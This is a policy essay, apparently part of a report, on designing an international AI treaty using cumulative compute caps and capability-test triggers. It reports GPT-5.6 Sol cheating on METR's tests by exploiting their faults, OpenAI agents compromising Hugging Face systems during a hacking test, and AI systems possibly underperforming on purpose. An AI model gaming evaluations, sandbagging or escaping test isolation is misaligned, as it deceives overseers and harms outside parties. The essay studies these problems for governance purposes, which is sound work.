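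That is a sensible way to spare small firms under a reporting rule, but under a cap it would invite salami tactics. If four companies in turn each added 30 percent to the compute of the model they received, and each measured its addition against that model, the last version would have taken 1.3^4 ≈ 2.9 times the original compute to train.

### The gaps these rules are meant to close

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways to increase a model's capability without increasing its compute count. It covers the AI Act and President Biden's executive order, which was still in force when they wrote, and proposes a correction for each loophole.

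According to their evidence, fine-tuning improves performance by a statistically significant margin of about 2 percent once it reaches 14.4 percent of the initial training compute, so they recommend counting it when it exceeds 15 percent. The post-training in the example amounts to 13.3 percent and would not count under this rule. An exemption of that size does little harm to a reporting threshold, but under a cap it would give developers another limit to stay just below.

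They suggest allowing for a saving of up to about tenfold from distillation and other ways of reusing a trained model. A regulator would then treat a student model trained with 2 × 10^23 operations as if it had taken up to 2 × 10^24. Model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a small trained model instead of training a large one from scratch, saves 20 to 76 percent of the compute. A run of 9 × 10^23 operations that used it would match an ordinary run of 1.1 × 10^24 to 3.75 × 10^24.

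The remaining gap is inference compute. Running a model with a hundred to a thousand times the usual compute can make up for training it with roughly a hundred times less. Pistillo and Villalobos want thresholds to account for this, but no method of adding up training runs can do so, because the extra operations happen each time someone uses the model.

They concede that these estimates come from experiments not designed to measure such savings. This is a serious drawback for a cap. Inspectors can check a count of operations against the hardware, but governments could argue over a multiplier somewhere between one and ten, and they would have to change it as methods improved.

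### Adding up a model's ancestors

Instead of multiplying by an estimate, a treaty could add the compute of every model that contributed to the new one:

total for a model = its own compute + the compute of all its ancestors

The ancestors include any model whose parameters the developer started from, any model that wrote training data for the new one, and the ancestors of those models. Counting them closes the distillation gap completely, and it also means that any model descended from one above the cap is itself above the cap. If the model that wrote the synthetic data in the example had taken 3 × 10^24 operations, the new model's total would be 4.22 × 10^24, and no reduction in the other stages could make it legal.

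Drafters who worry about rapid catching up might welcome that, because it would stop developers from using the dozens of existing large models as teachers. But such models wrote much of the recent text on the web, so a strict reading of the rule would forbid almost any new language model trained on current web pages. A cut-off date would make the rule workable, because text shown to be older than the date would add nothing to the new model's compute total.

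In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) would limit the total to what a developer itself spends or buys on the way to the final system, including the training of its own teacher models. DeepSeek-V3 illustrates why they include teacher models. Its widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model whose outputs helped to train it. They also object to a recommendation by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to leave out discarded branches. Under that recommendation, a developer that trained five candidate models with 2 × 10^23 operations each and kept the best would report only a fifth of the 10^24 operations it used.

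Under Casper and colleagues' principles, existing models and datasets that are free and openly available would not count towards the total, partly because records of how people made them are unreliable. A developer could exploit this by publishing a half-trained model and then continuing to train it as though someone else had made it. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers should still count anything they themselves released shortly before, for example within six months.

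The exemption for open resources would matter much more under a cap than under a reporting rule. A teacher model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations would add nothing to the total if someone else had released it freely. The draft treaty's separate limit on post-training covers developers who start from such a model's parameters, but not those who only train their own model on its answers.

Casper and colleagues would also exempt work done only to reduce risks, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that developers have no reason to skimp on it. If one of the two post-training rounds in the example qualified, the total would fall to 1.16 × 10^24. The main difficulty is showing that the work had no other benefit. They would require an itemised report that an auditor can check, with a justification for each exemption and estimate.

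### One run, one developer or one state

Counting by model works badly when a company produces dozens of nearly identical versions, so Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers might regulate developers or whole families of models instead.

A developer's total is useful because others can measure it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that companies renting out computing power estimate how much each customer has used. This estimate sets an upper limit on the size of any single run with that provider, even if nobody knows what the customer was doing. A customer who used 8 × 10^23 operations cannot have trained a model above the draft treaty's cap with that provider. One who used 5 × 10^24 might have trained a prohibited model or fifty legal ones of 10^23 each, so inspectors can use the figure to decide where to ask questions. This method misses customers who rent from several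 providers and projects divided among several companies. Casper and colleagues would treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, but that would not cover informal arrangements.

Laws can also identify developers by their spending or revenue. RAISE originally defined large developers as those that had spent more than $5 million on compute for one frontier model and more than $100 million in all. The amended version, like SB 53, reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Revenue is easy to audit, but a treaty could hardly use it, because a rich new laboratory with nothing to sell would escape those duties and a government laboratory has no revenue.

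Spending is more useful as a second trigger alongside compute. Casper and colleagues point out that text written by machines is cheap but takes a lot of compute, while text written by people is expensive and takes none. A developer could therefore stay below a limit on only one of these by switching to the other kind of text. Separate limits on compute and spending would prevent this. Auditors could also check what a developer paid for answers from another company's model when the developer cannot tell how many operations they took. At the draft treaty's cap, however, a run costs only about a million dollars, and the price keeps falling as chips improve.

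A yearly limit on each state's total training compute would work like the London Naval Treaty's limits on cruiser tonnage. Companies in the same country could not evade it by dividing work between them. But a yearly allowance of 10^25 FLOP would permit either ten runs at a cap of 10^24 FLOP or a single run at ten times that cap, so it could only supplement a limit on each model.

A country's total would also be very hard to measure accurately enough. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, a million H100s could perform about 3 × 10^28 operations in a year, most of them presumably to answer users. A 1 percent error in that figure equals about 300 runs at the cap. The parties would first need to separate training from other work, and inspectors who could do that reliably would already know most of what they needed to know about each run. The draft does allow the United States and China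 to limit the yearly production of AI chips, which indirectly restrains every country's total.

### Small clusters and a register of chips

All these totals depend on inspectors knowing where the training happens, and inspectors would miss training spread over many clusters that are each too small to register. The draft treaty already forbade spreading training this way, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that the original definition of a cluster made the ban difficult to enforce.

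The original definition covered any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. It treated chips as one group if they were in the same place, had fast connections or worked together on a job. The revised version adds a memory limit, so a group must go into a monitored facility if it exceeds either the computing capacity or the 1,280 gigabytes of memory of 16 H100s. Memory restricts how large a model the chips can work on, so the change makes small unregistered clusters less useful for training. MIRI calculates that it would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on such clusters and require five times as many sites. The extra sites would be harder to hide and need more technicians, who might talk. The exact factors are uncertain because the simulation behind them extrapolates from smaller published experiments.

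The treaty would pair this definition with a chip register. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would have to list every covered cluster, with the location, type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available and the links between them. It would have to update the list at least every 90 days, announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval before making it. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction. Otherwise a state could report working chips as broken and use them elsewhere.

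Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include some register of where chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten expect registration to work well for new chips, because few factories can make them and inspectors can track each chip from the factory. They expect efforts to find older hidden chips to fail first as the relevant clusters get smaller. Barnett adds that smuggled chips may have no sales records, and that governments expecting a treaty might stockpile chips beforehand or keep them in military sites closed to inspectors.

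The draft also prohibits states from splitting up a cluster to avoid registration, but it has no equivalent clause for training runs. Drafters could adapt the wording they already use for chips, so that training stages count together when they contribute to the same model.

### Objections to cumulative accounting

Adding a teacher model's training compute to each student's total can count the same operations more than once. Suppose training a teacher took 5 × 10^23 operations, and training each of its ten students took another 2 × 10^23. Each student's total is 7 × 10^23, which is legal. The ten totals add up to 7 × 10^24, although the developers performed only 2.5 × 10^24 operations. Counting the teacher for every student correctly measures the compute behind each model but overstates how much a country has used.

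Training can be counted twice when two versions of the same model are combined. If the versions share a base trained with 6 × 10^23 operations and each adds 10^23, the combined model has 8 × 10^23 operations behind it. Adding the versions' totals would give 1.4 × 10^24 and make a legal model illegal. Each training run in a model's ancestry should therefore have an identifier and be counted once.

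Missing records are a harder problem. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the Commission's guidelines acknowledge that modifiers may not know how much compute the original model took. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives two fixed figures that don't require knowing this, a third of 10^23 for general-purpose models and a third of 10^25 for those with systemic risk. A treaty body could similarly assign an official total to each well-known older or foreign model. Since outside estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two, some models would be wrongly counted as over or under the cap. But setting the totals before the treaty starts would at least prevent a new dispute every time someone used one of those models.

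Most people who adapt models do nothing that a treaty needs to control. A hospital might use 10^20 operations to fine-tune a model trained with 3 × 10^24 so that it can summarise the hospital's records. Full recursive counting would make this a violation. The laws in force avoid such results. The Commission expects most modifications to fall below its one-third line, and anyone who exceeds it has duties only for the modification itself. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only use, host or build on another company's model are not frontier developers under New York's law. The draft treaty does not restrict training runs below 10^22 operations.

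These exemptions can let through modifications that materially change what a model can do. Technology's Legal Edge reports that institutions have made such changes by fine-tuning a model on modest amounts of data, with far less than a third of the original compute. A compute limit that exempts the hospital can't reliably catch these cases. It is probably better to exempt small modifications by default but add up repeated ones by the same developer to the same model.

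Companies will also object to revealing their methods. An itemised record of a model's ancestry would show rivals which models served as teachers and how much effort went into each stage. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this risk to information security. The draft treaty would log access to training data and bar inspectors from removing storage devices, but it would still share information about declared runs with the United States and China. The technical body could instead certify a model's total and keep the details confidential, but each government would then have to trust the calculations of officials it does not control.

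#### Whether compute thresholds will fail anyway

The newsletter Hyperdimensional argued in autumn 2024, in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, that no refinement would keep compute thresholds useful for long. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more small companies, so legislators have to raise it. But better methods also give small models the abilities of today's large ones, which is a reason to lower it. Models that reason for longer before answering further weaken the connection between training compute and capability. The article accepts compute thresholds as a rough first way to identify the few largest developers, but argues that governments would do better to build institutions that can cope with AI than to try to control its development.

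The dilemma is a real problem for reporting rules but less of one for a cap, whose supporters accept that it will restrict small companies as well as large ones. Legislators have since responded to part of the criticism. The computing power used for reinforcement learning, which produces the reasoning models, now counts towards the total in California and will in New York, but the computing power used to run those models after training still does not.

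The sceptics are right that better accounting cannot address gains in efficiency. Adding the four stages together stops a developer from presenting one large project as several small ones, but it does not stop a developer from using 9 × 10^23 operations to train a stronger model than anyone could have trained with that amount last year. Cumulative accounting is useful only as long as the threshold remains a meaningful guide to a model's capability, which depends on how quickly the parties can lower it.

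### The monitored band as a safety margin

The draft treaty's monitored band runs from 10^22 operations to the cap of 10^24, so a violator who wanted to go unreported would have to keep each run below a hundredth of the cap, rather than just under it.

The band also lets inspectors add up separate training runs. Both post-training rounds in the example, at 6 × 10^22 each, fall inside it, so inspectors would have them on record. If monitoring began at 10^23, inspectors would have no record of the rounds, and the declared training would come to 9 × 10^23, which is below the legal limit. The synthetic data would still need a separate declaration, because generating it is not a training run, however much compute it uses.

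With the lower threshold at 10^22, each unreported run can add at most 1 percent of the cap. The parties could allow for a few of these runs by setting a working limit below the legal one. If inspectors approved no model whose declared stages exceeded 8 × 10^23, a developer at that limit would need at least 20 unreported runs to bring the true total to 10^24. Twenty runs of the maximum size would take a single permitted cluster of 16 H100s nearly five months. The margin would also absorb ordinary measurement errors. Weapons designers in the 1970s similarly had to aim below 150 kilotons to stay within that limit.

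Developers would complain, reasonably, that such a margin lowers the cap to 8 × 10^23, and they would hug the new limit just as closely. But a model that overshot the new limit by 5 percent would still be under the cap that the parties regard as dangerous to exceed, so the overshoot would be a matter for inspectors to correct.

Scher and colleagues say that watching medium-sized runs, those in the band, also lets inspectors notice when a given amount of compute starts to produce better models, and pause a run if its behaviour worries them. Inspectors would learn nothing from runs below the band. Barnett cites efficiency gains of 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At those rates, a run of 10^22 could match an original run of 10^24 within about one to four years, so the parties would have to lower the bottom of the band along with the cap.

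## Capability tests as triggers

A compute cap has to fall as methods improve, and nobody knows how fast. A capability trigger avoids having to guess the rate because the rule applies once a system shows a specified ability, such as breaking into well-defended computers unaided, regardless of how much compute went into it.

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^24 operations. As methods improve, smaller runs will produce it too. A fixed cap of 10^24 permits those runs, whereas a trigger applies to every model with the ability, provided someone tests the model. A trigger also covers gains from better tools or longer reasoning. Under a trigger, a large model without the ability would stay legal.

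### Testing before training ends

The main objection to capability triggers comes from MIRI, which points out that nobody knows a model's abilities until it exists. MIRI adds that a developer could cross a capability line by accident, which is harder to do with a compute limit because the developer can calculate the total beforehand.

Developers can reduce this problem by testing the checkpoints, or copies of the model, that they save during training. In Ho and colleagues' fitted equation, capability rises by 0.168 × ln(2) ≈ 0.12 units whenever compute doubles. GPT-5 scores 0.56 units above GPT-4.5 on the same scale, so testing at every doubling would divide a gap of that size into about five steps. In a run of 10^24 operations, the last three tests before the end would come at an eighth, a quarter and half of the total.

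That equation describes an average over many abilities, and a single ability can appear much faster. The parties would therefore need a warning level far enough below the actual limit that a model is unlikely to pass both between two tests. A partly trained model also lacks the post-training that makes its abilities usable. Testers would have to do some post-training on the checkpoint before testing it, or set the warning level lower to allow for what post-training would add.

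Tests can be dangerous too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the stronger isolation that the company then required for work that runs model-written code. Inspectors who tested checkpoints would need facilities at least as secure, and more frequent tests would create more opportunities for an escape.

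### How to build a trigger

The parties first have to define the ability precisely enough to test for it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests describing some behaviour that is clearly acceptable and some that clearly isn't, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. According to the article, this should be easier for a system that copies itself without approval than for one that seeks power, since persuading a user or asking for more computing time might or might not count as seeking power.

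OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a Critical level of cybersecurity capability. A model reaches this level if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. A treaty using this definition would have to specify how many systems are "many" and which ones count as hardened.

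GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, scored 100 percent on a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that those flaws had appeared in the model's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. It also asked experts to test the model against a well-protected browser and operating system. For abilities that involve helping people, testers can run an uplift study, which compares people using the AI with people working alone. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, a summary of a closed-door meeting of experts, recommends such studies for measuring manipulation.

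A test used as a trigger needs enough tasks to give a reliable score. Suppose the threshold is 50 percent and a model's true success rate is 45 percent. On a test with 20 tasks, the model has a 41 percent chance of reaching the threshold by luck. With 500 tasks, the chance is between 1 and 2 percent. But good tasks are expensive to write, and developers may train on them once they become public.

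The parties must also decide who does the testing and how hard the testers try to draw out the ability, a process researchers call elicitation. If a model succeeds at a task in 5 percent of attempts, a single attempt will probably suggest that it cannot do the task. In 50 attempts, it has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who can keep trying cares about the second figure. The rule should therefore specify the number of attempts, the tools and the computing time allowed.

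Testers also need a version of the model that does not refuse. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of prohibited requests. A test of the public version's hacking ability would largely measure its refusals.

Pistillo and colleagues point out that tests can show that a model has an ability, but proving that it lacks one is far harder. The article on the OECD's site would put the burden of proof on developers, as nuclear regulators do with plant operators. The article concedes that makers of current language models probably could not meet this burden. Applied strictly, the standard would prohibit most advanced models. If inspectors had to prove danger instead, ordinary testing failures would let dangerous models through.

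Finally, the parties agree in advance what happens when a model reaches the capability threshold. They could require the developer to stop the run, secure the model's parameters and admit more inspectors. Without such an agreement, they would have to negotiate the response when one side already had the model.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. Its results show how much a score can depend on how testers run a test, though the games do not measure a dangerous ability. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the games, reports its tests of the model with two harnesses. A harness is the software that presents tasks to a model and manages what the model remembers.

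The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness used features designed by OpenAI, preserved Astra's internal reasoning between requests, and condensed the history when it grew long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
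| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With a trigger at 80 percent, Astra would have stayed below it in every run with the Standard harness and exceeded it in every run with the stronger one, without any further training in between. The stronger harness was also cheaper, at $17,000 to $23,000 a run against $26,000 to $50,000, so testers could not have defended the weaker one as a way to save money.

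The effect was already known from an earlier model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when testers enabled two memory settings. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products, so ordinary users already had access to the stronger version.

ARC Prize reports both of Astra's scores because the Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the other set-up shows what a model can do with the features its maker has built for it. A trigger should use the highest score from any set-up that the developer or a determined user could reproduce, because the danger depends on what the model can do at its best.

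The parties would also have to keep the harness constant when they compare models over time. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two figures came from different harnesses. Governments that made the same mistake would greatly overestimate the jump in ability.

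OpenAI quoted the 99.9 percent figure when it launched Astra, as a company selling a model would be expected to. A company or government facing restrictions above 80 percent would have a strong incentive to quote the equally genuine 62.7 percent figure instead.

### An estimate that depends on cheating

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In some tasks, the model exploited faults in the test to find the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

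| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

If the trigger were set at 40 hours, or one working week, the usual practice would put the model well below it, and either alternative would put the model above it. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

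More careful scoring alone would not fix this. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. Estimates of several days or weeks therefore extrapolate beyond the longest tasks. A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, proposes halting development when an independent body measures a horizon of more than two months. Two months is roughly 350 hours of work. To measure that directly, testers would need tasks about that long, and skilled people would have to spend months completing them for comparison.

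The right way to count cheating depends on the ability being tested. Exploiting a flaw in the test is evidence of ability if the trigger concerns hacking, but it is little evidence of whether a model can carry out a long research project. The parties should agree on how to count cheating before testing, and replace any task found to have such a flaw. They would also have to set the exact wording of the model's instructions, because METR believes it can affect how often a model cheats.

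METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was a reasonable use of expert judgement, but a rival government would have had to trust both METR's judgement and OpenAI's scores, and could not have checked the conclusion against a number.

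### How OpenAI applied its own threshold

AI companies have written capability triggers for themselves, so their conduct is the closest thing to a trial of the idea. OpenAI published the first version of its policy in December 2023 and originally promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). In April 2025 it revised the policy and said it might release even a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

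The revised version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, has two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the revision, observed that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical model.

On 7 August 2026, after a few days of tests on Astra, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that the model had Critical abilities in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

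On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run remained on hold. Meanwhile, it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It resumed the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it declared Astra its first Critical model and, in the same announcement, judged the safeguards good enough for release. At first, only a small group of testers would get the most advanced hacking abilities.

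OpenAI gave the same two conditions for its definition on 7 August and on 1 September, and it applied them against its own commercial interest. The expert assessments it described covered one browser and one operating system, so a company that wanted to avoid the label could have argued that two was not "many". Because OpenAI acted at the "cannot rule out" stage, restrictions began over three weeks before it had settled the question. A treaty could copy this arrangement, with milder measures when the evidence is suggestive and stronger ones once it is firm.

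The consequences were much less fixed, since OpenAI worked out many of the details as it approached the threshold and decided for itself when the safeguards were sufficient. Crossing the threshold delayed Astra's release by some weeks but did not prevent it. None of this violated the framework, in which OpenAI never promised to stop at Critical. But it shows little about how a company would behave under a trigger that prohibited a model outright. The training pause is not clear evidence either, because OpenAI imposed it partly in response to the Hugging Face breach.

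OpenAI has since held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that models now need a safety review to advance from one stage to the next.

OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement looks weaker than the one for hacking. One objection in the LessWrong post is that a criterion requires progress between model generations to run at five times the normal speed for several months. By the post's calculation, about three years' worth of progress would have accumulated by then. Anthropic used a factor of two, according to the post. OpenAI also had not defined how to measure progress between generations, and at the time of GPT-5.5 it used no outside evaluators for this category. METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol in June partly addresses the complaint about outside evaluators.

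### Anthropic's revision, and the pull of competition

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This in effect moved the capability threshold, because a company in a close race could now cross it and continue development.

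OpenAI's 2025 exception for models that match a rival's release has a similar effect. When each company's restraint depends on its competitors, the least cautious one can loosen the limits for all of them. OpenAI raised this problem on 30 November, when it cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing its most capable models in September as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

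A treaty would remove some of this pressure by holding the competitors to the same limits. It would also be harder to rewrite quietly, since no party could change the text alone. The pressure would return if one government suspected that another was cheating.

### When a government controls the model

A company that refuses a test may face a fine, but a government can refuse by saying that the model is a military secret. Participants in the meeting that The Future Society summarised expected governments and companies to cite national security to escape red lines. A government could also let the testers in but give them too little time, or only the public version of the model. If the score was still high, the government could dispute the test harness. Systems can also underperform on purpose, or their owners can make them underperform, so a low score is weak evidence when the party being tested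 has not cooperated fully.

METR's work with OpenAI shows how much testers can depend on even a cooperative developer. The contract required METR to get approval for its report from OpenAI's communications and legal staff. METR says their review changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on confidential information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A government would probably demand at least as much control over what testers could publish.

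The parties could limit that control by agreeing to send the scores to all of them at the same moment, while the model and the most sensitive tasks stay inside a secure building. Wolitzky's analysis of private signals suggests that this would deter cheating better than a report one side could suppress. The treaty could also treat a refusal to be tested as if the model had crossed the threshold. An honest government might refuse in order to protect real secrets, so the resulting restriction should end as soon as the government admits the testers.

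The two sides could settle some disputes about method before the treaty begins. They could separately test the same openly available model and compare scores, much as American and Soviet scientists measured the same explosions in 1988. If one team got 40 percent and the other 75, they would know that their methods differed before either made an accusation.

Developers can also hug a capability threshold. Suppose the threshold is a score of 50 percent and a company stops training at 48. This is lawful, but the model's score may still rise. Astra's best score rose by 37 points when ARC Prize changed the harness, without more training. If a similar gain were possible on a test where danger began at 80 percent, the threshold would have to be about 43 percent. Developers would call that unreasonably strict, and for many models it would be.

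Small steps would be a problem here too, because most abilities improve gradually and any particular score is arbitrary. A government that has tolerated a model at 51 percent will find it awkward to object to one at 53. Measuring each model against the original threshold helps, as it does with compute. But with capability, the violator can also question whether a two-point difference is real, and a test with 20 tasks is too small to show that it is.

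### Proposals for international red lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree on prohibitions by the end of 2026. More than 50 organisations and 200 prominent people signed it, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates.

The article on the OECD's site separates prohibited uses, such as mass surveillance, from behaviours that a system must never show, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. A ban on a use can be enforced against the people responsible without testing the model's abilities. The understanding that Bessent reported from Shenzhen, that humans must take part in military decisions, is a limit on use. A ban on a behaviour requires developers to show beforehand that their systems will not behave that way, which involves all the difficulties of testing.

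The Future Society's meeting in London in December 2025 brought together 76 experts from 16 countries. A proposal for capability milestones that would automatically tighten restrictions, and could justify slowing or stopping development, gained support, but the participants had not yet defined the milestones. They noted that AI already helps to improve AI, which makes any threshold for self-improvement contentious. They also wanted regulators to hold companies to their own published policies, but the revisions by OpenAI and Anthropic show how easily a company can change its policy first. Another suggestion was that developers record commitments about a system's abilities and limits in a tamper-proof form before deploying it, which would at least expose later changes.

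In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI would measure progress towards the thresholds partly by perplexity, building on Pachocki's essay.

Perplexity is a compromise between measuring compute and testing capabilities. Developers can calculate it at any checkpoint with little compute, and better data or algorithms lower it, so it reflects many efficiency gains that a count of operations misses. But the parties would have to agree on a secret set of texts to measure it on. It would also probably miss much of the gain from reinforcement learning or a better harness, since these can make a model more useful without making it better at predicting ordinary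 text. So OpenAI wants other evaluations alongside it, but those would bring back the problems seen with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Compute to select models, tests to decide what follows

Pistillo and colleagues recommend using compute as a filter. Capability tests can then provide closer scrutiny of the models it selects, since thorough tests are too expensive to run on every model. Developers would know in advance that their model would be tested, but not whether it would pass.

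European law already contains a version of this. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold of 10^25 operations as a systemic risk if it finds that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, so staying just below the threshold doesn't guarantee an exemption. Companies have begun to connect the two kinds of rule. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that applies relevant parts of the company's capability policy to its duties under European and Californian law.

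The draft treaty's monitored band, from 10^22 to 10^24 operations, could serve as the filter. Inspectors would require tests at set points before letting a run continue. The designs differ in how they treat three imaginary runs.

| Design | 5 × 10^21 FLOP, dangerous model | 5 × 10^23 FLOP, dangerous model | 5 × 10^24 FLOP, harmless model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 10^24 alone | Permitted | Permitted | Prohibited |
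| Tests for every model, no cap | Stopped if the test works | Stopped if the test works | Permitted |
| Tests above 10^22, no cap | Permitted | Stopped if the test works | Permitted |
| Tests above 10^22 and a cap of 10^24 | Permitted | Stopped if the test works | Prohibited |

Testing every model would require inspectors to find and examine an enormous number of small runs, even though it looks best in the table. The realistic choice is between the last two designs, and it depends on how far the parties trust the tests. A failed test could let through a model of any size unless a cap limited training to 10^24 operations. The cap would keep some harmless large models illegal, but keeping it seems safer for now because one model could score 62.7 or 99.9 percent on the same games.

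Inspectors could save money by giving the model from every run in the band a quick automated test and sending only high scorers to human experts. The score that triggers referral would need to be low, because the experts would not examine any model that the quick test wrongly cleared. The parties could also use high scores to learn how much compute a given ability now takes, and so when to lower the cap and the bottom of the band.

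Some developers will want permission to train above the cap if they get a good test result. That would be fairer to harmless projects, but developers could exploit any weakness in the tests to exceed the cap, and a government could help its own companies by testing them leniently. If tests can only add restrictions, a weak test leaves the parties at least as well protected as they would be with the cap alone, as long as they don't relax the cap or the inspections because of a good score.
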